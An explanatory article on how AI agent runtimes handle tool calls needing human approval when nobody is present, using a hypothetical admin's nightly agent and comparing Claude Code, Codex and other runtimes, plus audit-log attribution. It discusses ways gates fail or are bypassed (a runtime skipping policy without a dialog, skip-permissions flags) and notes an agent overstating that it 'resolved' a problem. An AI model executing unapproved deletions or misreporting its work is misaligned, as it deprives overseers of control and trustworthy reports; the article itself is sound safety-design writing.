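# Unattended AI agent actions: what to do when no human can approve them, and whom the audit log should name

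## What is an unattended agent action, and what can happen when it needs approval?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions towards a goal and other software carries them out. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as reading a file, running a command, sending an email or querying a database. A language model alone can do none of these things because it only takes in and produces text.

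The agent runtime, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around the model. It works in a loop. The runtime gives the model the task, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to perform one operation. The call contains the name of a tool and the values to use, such as "delete file" and a path. The runtime checks the call against its rules, executes or blocks it, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The loop usually ends when the model replies without a call.

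The model therefore proposes actions, and the runtime decides whether to execute them. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a runtime around that separation in *Agentao*, where the application that contains the runtime authorises the execution of the model's proposals. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness has to settle, including which tools to offer, what permissions each one gets, where commands run and when a risky action needs a person's approval.

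Tools differ in how much harm a bad call can do. A read-only tool returns information and should change nothing outside the agent, while a write-capable tool can modify data, send messages, spend money or alter permissions.

An unattended agent action is a tool call that comes up during an unattended run, when no person is available to answer an approval request. Most of these calls are harmless and don't need approval. The difficult ones are those that somebody decided in advance a person must approve.

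### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a fairly typical set of permission rules. An allow rule lets a call run without confirmation, an ask rule makes the runtime stop and request confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. The runtime checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are. If a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect. Similarly, a broad ask rule still produces a prompt when a narrower allow rule covers the same call.

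A deny rule that names an entire tool hides the tool from the model, while a deny rule for a pattern, such as any command that begins with "rm" (which deletes files), leaves the tool available and blocks only the matching calls. The runtime enforces these rules regardless of how the model interprets them. Written instructions such as "don't touch production" influence what the model attempts but don't change what the runtime permits.

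Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin reduce the design of such rules to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) answers both for a platform where agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, the agent can edit files inside the user's project directories without approval. It needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own configuration could loosen its permissions. It also needs approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

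The check that stops these calls is an approval gate, and a call waiting there is a held call. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them pause for a human decision at run time. They also estimate that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Their count includes any system that ships with such a mechanism, so it doesn't show what each system does when nobody sees a prompt.

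### Runs with nobody to ask

"Ask" assumes that a person is at a screen. When Claude Code holds a shell command, it shows the command with a short description, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a menu of options from yes to no. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's toolkit can write a function that receives the calls their rules don't decide. Either way, something has to answer. Scheduled jobs and similar systems "have no one to ask", according to the UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build*.

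Several kinds of run lack that person:

- Scheduled jobs start by the clock. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* has the example of an agent that, every night at 2 a.m., takes the top bug from a team's list, attempts a fix and drafts the code change for review.
- Build pipelines are the automatic steps that test and package software after a change. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* explains how to run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside them, with its approval settings fixed before the start.
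- Event triggers let another program start the agent. In Anthropic's cloud service for scheduled tasks, a monitoring tool can start a run when errors pass a threshold, and so can a newly proposed code change. The user's laptop may be closed at the time.
- Background sub-agents are agents that another agent has started to do part of its job. If there is a person at all, that person is usually talking to the parent agent and may never see what the child requests.
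- Some runs begin with a user present and outlast the user's evening. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers. When it reaches the account's usage limit it can sleep until the limit resets, then carry on, by which time whoever launched it may well have gone home.

That last kind of run makes it awkward to label a program permanently "attended" or "unattended". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes deciding this separately for each turn, meaning each round of work the agent does in response to a new message. The runtime treats a turn as attended only if at least one of the messages that triggered it is marked as coming from the person. It would be simpler for each turn to inherit the status of the one before, but then a turn triggered hours later by an automatic message, such as a notice that a usage limit has reset, would run with the authority of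 someone who had already left. The paper marks its rule as "believed", which suggests a design judgement more than a test result.

### Dana's backups

Suppose Dana looks after a company's servers. In March she scheduled an agent to start at 02:00 every night, check the machines, deal with routine faults and write a report. Her rules allow the agent to read logs and measure disk space, but require it to ask for approval before deleting files or restarting services.

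At 02:07, the agent finds a full disk. It has read the logs, which show that a service can no longer write its data and that old backups take up most of the space. The model proposes two calls, one to delete the old backups and one to restart the service. Both calls match an ask rule, so they need approval, but Dana is asleep.

The plan may well be right, and leaving the disk full could keep the service down until morning. But the deletion is riskier than the restart. Someone can repeat or repair a bad restart, whereas a deleted backup may be gone for good, and a model could misjudge which backups count as "old". In the scale of effects in UT Austin's lecture, reading logs is in the lowest tier, where the agent may proceed by itself. Deleting data is in the highest, where the default is a second person's agreement or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks, extra logging and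 a review afterwards.

According to the lecture, Dana did not approve these actions when she wrote the instruction in March, even though a full disk is a routine fault. An approval covers one exact effect, with its targets, time and preconditions, and never a goal. Dana could not have examined in March a list of files that did not yet exist. Anthropic likewise does not treat a scheduled task's prompt as approval for actions during the run, because the trigger shows only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt earlier. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a design for governing deployed agents, separates permission to submit work to an agent from approval, which is a human decision about the scope of a particular action, made where a policy demands it.

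People can approve a class of actions in advance by writing an allow rule. If Dana had written one for deleting backups older than ninety days, the call would not have been held. She put deletion on the ask list instead, which is better evidence of what she wanted to happen at 02:07 than a general phrase about routine faults.

The runtime now has a held call and no Dana. One of six things can happen.

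- Run anyway: the runtime executes the deletion because its designers left out the prompt for unattended runs, as in an earlier version of Anthropic's cloud service that Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes.
- Hang: the runtime puts up a prompt that nobody sees, and the run sits there with no deadline and no notice to anyone.
- Refuse: the runtime returns a "no" to the agent at once, as Anthropic's Claude Code does by default when a script starts it without a screen, and the agent continues with whatever else it may do.
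- Queue: the runtime saves the call and the state of the run, notifies an approver and resumes after a decision, an arrangement that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sets out for business software.
- Pass to an automated reviewer: a second model or program decides in Dana's place, which is the purpose of the feature in OpenAI's *Auto-review*.
- Fail because the tool was never offered: Dana's configuration gave the nightly agent no means of deleting files, so the agent can only report the full disk.

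Dana can't tell a hang from a queue while she is in bed. In the morning, she finds a saved request if the action was queued, but after a hang she has to discover for herself that the run stopped at 02:07. One product can produce several of these outcomes on the same night. In Anthropic's current cloud service, a classifier (a model that evaluates proposed actions) normally decides whether to allow calls that would otherwise wait for approval, but a call that matches an explicit ask rule still stops until someone opens the run and answers.

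### Whose name goes in the log

If the backups are deleted, a server records the deletion in its audit log, which people use afterwards to establish who did what. Many logs have a single field for the user, and the agent may well have been working through Dana's account. Anthropic warns users of its scheduled tasks that anything a task does through their linked accounts "appears as you". The log entry could then read "02:07, dana, delete, fourteen backup files".

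Dana requested a maintenance run in March, but nobody requested this deletion, so it is unclear whether the log should show that she did. The approval gate can't settle this because it serves a different purpose. *PegasusAI Studio* distinguishes identity, which links an agent's actions to a user, from authorization, which determines the actions that the agent may take alone. A runtime could therefore handle the 02:07 call correctly and still record the wrong name for it.

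The single field combines several roles, each of which can be filled by a different principal. A principal is any identity, human or not, to which a system can attribute a request or grant a permission.

The requester is the principal that asked for this particular action. If Dana types "delete the backups from before June", she is the requester. The action at 02:07 has no requester. The agent was running then because of her schedule, and a log can record that separately.

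The actor is the principal that carried out the action, which is the agent in both cases.

The approver is the principal whose decision releases a held call. This is Dana if she finds the request at 07:30 and says yes, or the reviewing model if the runtime sends the call to one. Approving a proposal is different from making it, and some products already reflect this. Claude Tag, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that works in the Slack messaging service, adds an attribution line when it posts outside the conversation where someone gave it the task. The line reads "on behalf of" or "approved by" a named person, depending on where the task came from.

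The credential owner is the principal whose account or key the agent used. This might be Dana, or it might be the company if the agent has a service account, which is made for software and belongs to no individual. Claude Tag, for example, normally works through service accounts that an administrator has set up when it is in a shared channel, and through the user's own connections when it is in a private conversation. Its access in a channel is the same whether a person or a schedule started the work, so you can't tell from the credentials alone whether anybody asked for it.

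The accountable owner is the person or organisation that answers for the agent, whether or not they requested a given action. For the nightly schedule, that could be Dana, her manager or the company.

| Role | Afternoon: Dana types the order | 02:07: Dana is asleep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requester | Dana | Nobody |
| Actor | The agent | The agent |
| Approver | Dana | Nobody, unless a person or an automated reviewer decides |
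| Credential owner | Dana, or the company through a service account | Dana, or the company through a service account |
| Accountable owner | Dana, her manager or the company | Dana, her manager or the company |

In the afternoon, recording a single name causes few problems, because Dana can fill every role except the actor's. At night, the same field wrongly attributes the decision to her, so a colleague looking for a missing backup will ask her about a decision she never made. The error is worse for someone investigating a possible break-in, because a deletion from Dana's account in the small hours looks much like someone using a stolen password. Jin and colleagues list a related threat to agent runtimes: after a failure, the operators can't determine which tool call or decision caused it.

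Removing Dana's name from the entry entirely would also lose useful information, because she wrote the schedule and the rules, and whoever restores the backups will need to talk to her. A more accurate entry would name the agent as the actor, point to the March schedule and its owner, and put a sentinel identity in the requester field. This is a reserved value that means no human requested the action, and it can never be assigned to a person.

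## Why should a missing approver not count as permission?

Of the six things that can happen to Dana's held call, only running it anyway treats her silence as a yes. The argument against doing that has three steps:

1. Dana made deletion wait for approval because someone has to judge whether a particular deletion is right.
2. When nobody answers, nobody has made that judgement.
3. The call is therefore as unauthorised after the unanswered prompt as it was before, and the runtime shouldn't execute it.

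The first premise is sometimes false, because people keep the ask rules that a product came with, and many prompts concern harmless calls. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026), a vendor's guide to the Claude Code option that turns prompts off, reports an Anthropic finding that users approve 93% of permission prompts. So perhaps the absent person would have said yes. But that second-hand figure is an average over all prompts, so it can't identify the calls that a person would have stopped. If an ask rule mostly catches harmless calls, its owner can move those calls to the allow list, whereas treating absence as a yes would also let the dangerous ones through.

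Silence sometimes counts as consent between people, which is a problem for the second premise. A committee chair, for example, may circulate minutes and treat them as agreed unless someone objects by Friday. That works because the members received the minutes, had time to object and knew what their silence would mean, but Dana met none of these conditions at 02:07.

### Fail-safe defaults

The principle is much older than AI agents. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives a human the chance to judge whether they need it. An approval gate is close to a prescript.

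The tutorial also sets out eight design principles, including fail-safe defaults, which it credits to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless specified conditions permit it. Designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and refusing by default covers them. It also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person notices, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

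At an approval gate, the runtime needs a positive decision before it executes a held call. A system "fails closed" when it blocks an action because the check required to permit that action cannot be completed.

The argument about mistakes is weaker when an agent runs unattended, though. A wrongful refusal is safe partly because somebody notices it quickly, and at 02:07 nobody is there to notice. If the agent fails closed without reporting it, a job could go undone for weeks.

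### Older software with nobody at the keyboard

Linux administrators use sudo to run a command with another account's powers, usually the administrator's, and sudo may ask for a password first. In non-interactive mode, sudo doesn't prompt at all, and if the command needs a password, it prints an error and exits, according to the manual page *sudo(8)*. With an ordinary prompt, sudo also exits if nobody answers within a time limit, which is five minutes by default.

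SSH, a tool for logging in to other machines, has a similar setting called BatchMode. NetBSD's copy of the manual recommends it for scripts and other jobs where no user is present. The older wording mentioned only passwords and passphrases. OpenSSH's *clarify that BatchMode applies to all interactive prompts* (2020) extended the description to questions such as host key confirmation, where a person vouches for an unfamiliar server's identity. BatchMode removes these prompts without answering them, so a login that depends on a typed password can't succeed.

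On Linux desktops, polkit controls whether a program may use a privileged service, such as one that formats disks. Debian's manual, *polkit*, describes separate defaults for active sessions at the machine, inactive sessions at the machine, and any client. Each default can be yes, no or a demand for a password. Williams explains in the note to a code change, *policy*, that polkit evaluates each default separately and treats any that a policy file omits as "no".

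De Goede (2014), in *PSA*, quotes a message in which Stef Walter complained that many services in the Fedora distribution demanded a password in the active session and refused everyone else. This locked out administrators who had logged in over the network, even though they were present and could have typed a password. The absence of a dialog is therefore poor evidence that nobody is present, and a runtime should look for another way to reach someone before concluding that nobody can answer.

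Windows can also deny requests automatically. When a standard user starts a program that needs administrator rights, Windows asks for an administrator's name and password by default. Microsoft's *User Account Control* lists automatic denial as the best practice instead, and STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Windows 11 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) requires it, partly to reduce credential theft. According to Tenable's *User Account Control*, most enterprises whose staff use standard accounts choose denial to cut help desk calls. This precedent is less close because the user is at the computer and only the administrator is missing.

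None of these programs treats a missing answer as a yes. But a password prompt mainly checks the user's identity, while an agent's approval gate requires a person to judge whether an action is a good idea. SSH's host key question is the closest match, because it also requires a person to judge something other than their own identity.

### A check that ran only when it could ask

ConnectOnion, which makes software for building agents, found that its own product treated a missing approver as permission. ConnectOnion's *Auto Is a Boundary, Not a Bypass* describes the product's Auto mode as a way to allow narrow work in a local workspace without repeated approval, while riskier actions stay under review.

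ConnectOnion's *No Dialog Is Not Approval* (August 2026) describes a case in which a missing approver counted as permission. Someone started an agent from the command line in Auto mode, with no browser or other channel for approvals, and asked it to write one test file outside its project. The agent wrote the file without the runtime requesting approval. When the same request came through the company's chat interface, the runtime classified it as a write outside the workspace and denied it.

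The cause was an old shortcut in the code, which ran the policy only when the agent had a way to show a dialog, because some of the policy's decisions were "ask". Otherwise, an older approval function let the call through. The shortcut spared programmers from prompts when they used the software as a library in their own programs. But it also skipped the checks on file paths and effects, so calls that the policy would have denied went through along with those that needed approval. The write outside the workspace should have failed whether or not anyone was available to approve it.

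Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, covers this mistake. It requires a system to check that every access is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers may be tempted to make exceptions.

To fix the bug, ConnectOnion's developers made the runtime apply the same policy everywhere, keep its allow and deny decisions, and change only "ask" to deny when nobody can answer. They rejected denying every call in a run without a dialog because that would have made Auto useless. Auto is supposed to read files in the workspace, make reversible edits there and run focused checks unattended, and these calls didn't need approval when a person was present either.

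The developers' tests check that a run without a dialog can edit a file inside the workspace but can't read or write outside it or use an unknown tool. An operator who wants to allow more can explicitly choose Full access for a bounded turn, though even then the agent can't rewrite protected control files. This is the company's own account of one bug, and it doesn't establish how common the mistake is. It does show that following the principle can cause little disruption, since calls that never needed an approver carry on as before.

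### Turning the prompts off in a container

Some teams deliberately remove permission prompts. Claude Ops is a monitoring agent that runs Claude Code on a schedule inside a Docker container, which separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine. *ADR-0028*, a record of a design decision, explains that nobody is at the terminal, so the first prompt would hang the run indefinitely. The developers considered feeding an automatic "yes" to the prompts, writing a wrapper program to answer and log them, and rebuilding the system on Anthropic's toolkit, but chose Claude Code's built-in option, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

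This is more defensible than "silence means yes" because the operator has decided beforehand that most calls in this container don't need a person's approval. Those calls no longer have an approval step. Whether the decision is sound depends on what else limits the agent.

Claude Ops relies mainly on lists of allowed and disallowed tools. According to its record, Claude Code still rejects any tool missing from the allowed list. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, calls to unlisted tools go through when prompts are bypassed, although deny rules still work. The record may have been accurate for an earlier version, and it does note that an upgrade could weaken the lists. It suggests checking for this by trying a blocked tool and confirming that Claude Code rejects it. Because deny rules still work, that test would pass today even if the allowed list had no effect. The agent would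 then be running under a list of exclusions, which is the arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

The container provides a separate layer of protection. Anthropic tells users to run sessions without approval prompts only inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox software, because their system then depends on the isolation for protection. Isolation can limit which files the agent reads and changes and which machines it connects to, so if a command deletes the wrong directory inside the container, the rest of the computer survives. Anthropic also publishes an example container whose firewall blocks unapproved destinations, and says this setup supports unattended work without approval prompts.

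Isolation has gaps, however. An agent with any outgoing network connection can leak data it can read, and one with write access to a project can damage that project. If the agent can also write to its own configuration, it may leave behind permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the agent.

Valid credentials are a more serious gap for an agent that manages servers. Suppose Dana's container holds a key to the company's backup service and the firewall permits the connection. The agent can delete every backup without escaping the container, because the deletion happens on another machine and the service accepts the key. Anthropic's cloud sessions reduce this risk for code repositories by keeping the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issuing narrower credentials inside it. Narrower credentials limit what an agent can do, but they don't prevent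 an unwise deletion within their scope.

This matters for Claude Ops because its highest tier exists to repair faults, and another of the project's design records lists no Linux capability restrictions beyond Docker's defaults. Docker treats permission rules and sandboxing as complementary in its own agent software. Its profile for unattended runs denies calls not classed as safe unless a custom rule allows them, but Docker says the profile is not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

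### When doing nothing causes harm

Suppose the service Dana's agent found at 02:07 delivers test results to a hospital, and only deleting the old backups would restore it before morning. Refusing to delete them would then carry its own risk, because the hospital would be without the service until at least morning. Saltzer and Schroeder count denying authorised users access to information as a kind of security violation, although they have an intruder in mind. They also present their principles as warnings, and ask designers to review any departure carefully.

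Blocking the call does more harm during the outage, but Dana still hasn't looked at the files or judged whether to delete them. The gate is there to check the model's judgement, including any confident judgement that the emergency justifies deletion. If a claim of emergency were enough to release the call, a misread log or a false error message from an attacker would also release it.

The case shows that somebody should have planned for it. The company can authorise the action beforehand, or give a person a way to take emergency powers on the night.

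### Advance authorisation

Dana could have written a rule in March that let the agent restart this service once if the disk was full and the service had stopped writing data. That would be a human decision made in advance. She would need the authority to make it, and the rule would have to specify the action, the target and conditions that the runtime can check itself. A limit on repeats and an expiry date would keep the rule from being used beyond the circumstances she had in mind. "Keep the service running" would not be enough, because it leaves the choice of action to the model.

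polkit has rules of this kind. One example in Debian's manual lets a group of engineers operate a particular model of disk without authenticating. The manual reserves such rules for system administrators and special-purpose systems, and forbids applications to include their own. An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own allow list for the same reason.

A permission can easily cover more than the person who gave it intended. polkit can keep an authorisation for a short period, such as five minutes, and during that time it accepts another request for the same kind of action even if the details differ. ConnectOnion similarly had an old rule that allowed every command beginning with "co", which in unattended runs would have included deployment, email and payments. Its developers restored only the status and browser commands, and they acknowledge that permissions based on a command's effects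 would eventually be clearer than rules based on its text.

Restarts suit advance authorisation better than deletions do. Dana could still authorise deleting backups older than ninety days if a complete newer copy exists elsewhere, but the runtime would have to verify that copy itself rather than rely on the model's report. Some products also limit what can be authorised in advance. In Claude Code, no allow rule can approve deleting a path that the software recognises as critical.

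### Break-glass access

Rules written in advance cover only the emergencies that somebody foresaw. Break-glass access gives a person extra powers in an emergency and makes any use of them easy to notice. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency.

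The company has to set up emergency access, including the safeguards in the UT Austin lecture's emergency procedure, and test it before anyone needs it. The access should end when the emergency does.

Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a related idea, a system that reliably records breaches it might not prevent. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but the damage will be obvious. They were doubtful about relying on this in computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record. A break-glass log therefore needs to be kept where neither the agent nor the person using the emergency powers can alter it.

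For Dana's company, break-glass access means waking an on-call engineer, who can examine the fourteen backup files, decide whether the outage justifies losing them and use the emergency account to delete them. If the agent could use that account by itself, it would have a standing permission that triggers an alarm when used, and the company should examine that permission as strictly as any other advance rule.

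## How does an agent runtime refuse a call that nobody can approve?

If Dana has written no advance rule for a full disk and the company has nobody on call, the runtime should refuse the deletion. The runtime goes through its rules until it reaches one that requires a person's approval. Because it has no way to reach anyone, it returns an error to the model instead of a result, and the run usually continues. A runtime could also end the run at the first refusal, but then one blocked call would prevent the rest of Dana's checks that night.

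### Claude Code's order of checks

Suppose Dana's scheduler starts Claude Code with the `-p` option, which runs a task without an interactive screen. Each call then goes through up to six steps, of which the deny, ask and allow rules are three. Anthropic lists them in this order:

1. Hooks are small programs that the operator attaches to the runtime. A hook can block a call, but if it allows one, the deny and ask rules still apply.
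2. Deny rules come next.
3. Ask rules follow, and a matching call goes to whoever answers prompts.
4. The permission mode is a setting for the whole session. One mode accepts file edits inside the project, for example, and another accepts almost everything.
5. Allow rules come after the mode. Claude Code also approves some harmless calls at this step without a rule, such as reading a file in the project.
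6. The developer's own function, known as a callback, receives whatever the earlier steps left undecided.

Dana's deletion gets as far as the ask rules. At 02:07 there is no screen and no callback, so Claude Code denies the call.

A hook can also crash before it decides anything. In November 2026, Anthropic added an option to its developer toolkit that blocks the action when a hook callback fails. Without it, the action runs, so Dana's company needs the option if it relies on a hook to protect its backups.

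### What dontAsk mode refuses

Claude Code has a mode called `dontAsk` for runs like Dana's. It denies any call that would otherwise prompt for approval, so the run never waits for input. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it for build pipelines with an exact list of permitted tools. In its example, the agent runs a project's test suite with rules that allow one test command and file reads.

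Calls that need no approval in an ordinary session still run in `dontAsk`, even if they aren't on that list. They include file reads inside the working directories, read-only shell commands and calls that start a sub-agent. To remove a built-in tool completely, the operator has to deny it by name.

When a parent agent runs in `dontAsk`, a sub-agent still runs in whatever mode the developer set for it, so one with permission to edit files can edit them without asking. Since v2.1.267, however, Claude Code has refused to give a sub-agent of a `dontAsk` parent the mode that bypasses prompts.

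In the other direction, `dontAsk` refuses some calls even when an allow rule matches them:

- calls that also match an ask rule
- the built-in tool for putting a question to the user
- outside tools whose server marks them as needing a person's answer
- tools for connected services that the organisation has set to "ask"
- commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical path, such as the user's home directory
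- file reads from network locations
- custom tools that the developer has marked "always ask".

For most of these, somebody has specified that a person must answer each time, so an allow rule written in advance doesn't count as an answer.

Extensions, which Claude Code calls mods, weaken the guarantee because a mod that the operator has installed can approve some calls that `dontAsk` would otherwise deny. Since 9 November 2026, a mod's own tool calls raise no prompt, even under an ask rule, although deny rules still apply to them. According to Anthropic, mods that Claude writes don't load in `dontAsk`. For an agent that runs unattended overnight, the simplest precaution is to install no mods.

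### The default for scripts, and a flag for absence

Many scripts run Claude Code without choosing a mode. Since v2.1.302, which Anthropic released on 16 October 2026, these runs start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a hook, a callback or a designated approval tool permits it. Earlier versions could start such a run in auto mode, in which a classifier decides, if Claude Code hadn't fetched certain settings from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says this could happen on a machine with telemetry switched off or one that reaches Claude through another company's cloud. The same script could therefore have a call refused on one machine and judged by the classifier on another.

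An agent in manual mode can still hang. If it runs inside a larger program with a callback, Claude Code waits for the callback to return, and Anthropic tells developers that the callback can stay pending indefinitely. If the wait would be longer than the process can reasonably keep running, the process should save the request and exit, which is a form of queueing.

Anthropic added the option `--permission-prompts none` on 2 September 2026 in v2.1.259. Anthropic's *CLI reference* says that `none` makes Claude Code deny permission prompts, while the default, `host`, sends them to the surrounding program. The rules, hooks and chosen mode still apply first, so the option affects only calls that would otherwise have produced a prompt, and a hook made for permission requests can still approve those. After a denial, Anthropic explains, Claude Code tells the model that nobody can approve the request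 and that it shouldn't try again, and the run continues. Claude Code also removes the tools that only a person can answer, so the model can't call them. Older versions reject the option as unknown, so the job fails before the agent has done anything.

Refusing tool calls doesn't cover everything a person would normally confirm. When someone opens a project interactively, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. A `-p` run skips that question and runs the project's hooks and connects to the tool servers the project names, even if nobody has ever trusted the folder. The `--bare` option ignores those hooks and servers, and Anthropic plans to make it the default for `-p`.

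### Other runtimes

OpenAI's Codex refuses calls differently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control: a sandbox that limits what commands can technically do, and an approval policy that determines when Codex must ask. An earlier edition of OpenAI's documentation describes `codex exec`, the command for scripts, as never asking for approval and running read-only by default. With those defaults, the sandbox would block Dana's deletion, and the call would never be held for approval.

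Older instructions for Codex can be misleading. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has removed the `--full-auto` option, which many scripts used to permit edits, and retired an approval policy called `untrusted`. Vaughan's replacement settings let the agent write in its workspace and set the approval policy to `never`, which means the agent never asks for approval. Combined with Codex's full-access sandbox setting, the `never` policy would let the agent delete Dana's backups, because no layer would be left to stop it.

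ZeroClaw, an AI assistant from zeroclawlabs, has separate approval code for runs that arrive through a messaging channel. In these runs, version 0.6.9 denies any call that would have needed an approval prompt, except for shell commands. Those skip this check because the shell tool has its own list of permitted commands and its own risk policy, which lets through harmless commands such as listing files. An operator can put the shell tool on the "always ask" list, which makes the runtime deny every shell command that comes through a channel. With that setting, Dana would be safe from the deletion, but her agent could no longer measure disk space if it uses a shell command to do so.

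Mastra Code, another coding agent, has a `deny` permission mode. Mastra's *Headless mode* gives an example that combines it with a ten-turn limit for a build job, and describes the result as "no unattended tool execution". That sounds broader than Dana needs, since her agent has to read logs.

| Runtime and setting | What happens to a call that needs approval |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code with `-p` and no callback | Refuses it, and the run continues |
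| Claude Code with a callback that nobody answers | Hangs |
| Claude Code with `--permission-prompts none` | Refuses it, and drops tools that only a person can answer |
| Codex exec, read-only sandbox | Never asks, and the sandbox blocks edits and network access |
| Codex exec, full access and policy `never` | Executes it |
| ZeroClaw through a messaging channel | Refuses it, but leaves shell commands to a separate check |
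| Mastra Code in `deny` mode | Refuses it |

### How a runtime knows that nobody is there

A runtime can't observe Dana sleeping. It relies on indirect signals, and each of them can be wrong.

The most common sign that nobody can approve a call is a missing terminal. Without one, the runtime can't put a prompt on a screen, but a person may still be reachable in some other way, as the Fedora administrators who had logged in over the network were. Similarly, someone who has just messaged ZeroClaw's assistant on Telegram is probably still holding the phone, yet the code for its messaging channels handles calls as if there were no operator to ask. A terminal can also be open when nobody is there, because its owner has gone home. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting for that case, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, which makes Claude Code refuse a call in a terminal session when it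 would otherwise wait for an answer.

A callback doesn't guarantee that anyone is available to approve a call. It may lead to an approval screen that someone watches all day, or to a browser tab that its owner closed last week.

The operator can tell the runtime that nobody will answer by passing `--permission-prompts none`. This is the best signal for Dana's job because she knows when it runs. But she sets the flag when she writes the script, so if she runs the script by hand one afternoon to test it, the runtime refuses the deletion even though she is watching. The runtime can also ignore such a setting, as Anthropic's cloud sessions do, without warning, when `dontAsk` comes from a settings file.

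Finally, a runtime can ask for approval and refuse the call if nobody replies in time. Since v2.1.281, Claude Code has shown a two-minute countdown when an agent in auto mode or bypass mode tries to delete a critical path from a terminal session. If the time runs out, Claude Code denies the command and suggests to the model what to do instead. Two minutes is short for someone who has stepped away. Pressing any key stops the countdown, which gives a slow reader more time, but if that person then walks away, the prompt stays open indefinitely.

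A runtime that wrongly treats Dana as absent refuses a call she could have approved, while one that wrongly treats her as present leaves the run hanging. Neither error deletes the backups as long as the runtime requires an explicit yes. ZeroClaw's terminal prompt accepts "yes" and "always", or their first letters, and treats everything else as a no, including an empty line and input it can't read. For a scheduled job, it makes sense to declare at the start that nobody is present. A timer is more useful for runs that somebody meant to watch.

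A new approval prompt can stop an unattended job that used to finish. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a check that prompted for approval before a web or shell call sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check and made it refuse calls instead of prompting, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop there.

### What a useful refusal contains

"Permission denied" gives the model very little to work with. It can't tell whether a rule forbids the action permanently, whether an approver is missing or whether the network failed, and a sensible next step would be different in each case. Dana's runtime could return four pieces of information:

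| Part | Example at 02:07 |
| --- | --- |
| Reason | Deleting files needs a person's approval, and this run has no approver. |
| Retry | Another attempt during this run will get the same answer. |
| Observed state | The runtime deleted nothing. All fourteen backup files exist and the disk is still full. |
| Next step | List the files with their dates and sizes in the report, then continue the other checks. |

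Claude Code's message for unattended runs covers the reason and the retry. The observed state is harder to supply because the runtime can report that it didn't execute the command, but it has to check the disk again to report whether it is still full.

The state matters most when a call fails partway through. An outside tool server may accept a call, begin work and then ask the user a question. If nobody answers, the call eventually times out, and the server may already have changed something. Since 23 October 2026, Claude Code's error message for this situation in non-interactive sessions has included a notice that no answer came and that the model shouldn't repeat the call. This is good advice because a second attempt could duplicate whatever the server did before it asked, but checking what the server did would be better still.

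A proposed next step has to fit the reason for the refusal. In October 2026, Anthropic changed its desktop app and VS Code extension so that, in bypass mode, they refuse dangerous deletion commands at once and include a hint for rewriting them. For instance, if a command would delete whatever a variable points to, the agent can write out the exact path instead. Rewriting is reasonable there because the command was refused for being ambiguous. Dana's rule is about the deletion itself, so a hint to rephrase the command would be useless, because no rewording should get it through.

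### Dana's run after the refusal

At 02:08 the runtime refuses both calls, and the service stays down. The agent can still read logs and measure disk space, so it works out how quickly the disk filled and lists the fourteen backup files. Then it checks the remaining machines and writes its report.

A refusal blocks one call, but other calls in the model's plan may depend on it. Suppose Dana had written the advance rule that allows one restart when the disk is full. The runtime checks each call separately, so it would refuse the deletion and execute the restart. The service would start, fail to write its data and stop again, and the agent would have used up its only restart. Dana's rule should therefore require free disk space before the restart, and the agent should send dependent calls one at a time.

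Steps the agent took before the refusal can also cause trouble. If the agent had an allow rule for pausing the backup job, it might have done so at 02:05 to stop new backups from landing on the full disk. The job would still be paused after the refusal, and unless someone restarted it, the company would have no backup from the following night either. The agent should undo such a step if its rules permit and it is safe to do so. Otherwise, it should put the pause at the top of the report.

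The report needs somewhere to go, too. A report saved on the full disk may never reach Dana.

She also shouldn't depend on the model's account of the night. A model can write that it "resolved the disk problem" when it only diagnosed it. Claude Code keeps its own list of refused calls and, in its streaming output format, includes that list in the final result. A short script can read the list and alert Dana if it contains anything. The exit status is a poor substitute, because a run that continues after two refusals may well finish normally. Anthropic documents a zero for success and another number for a failed run, so a scheduler that checks only the exit status would then report success.

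A hang leaves less of a record than a refusal. If a supervising program terminates Claude Code while it is waiting for an answer to a prompt, Claude Code records no result for the unfinished turn.

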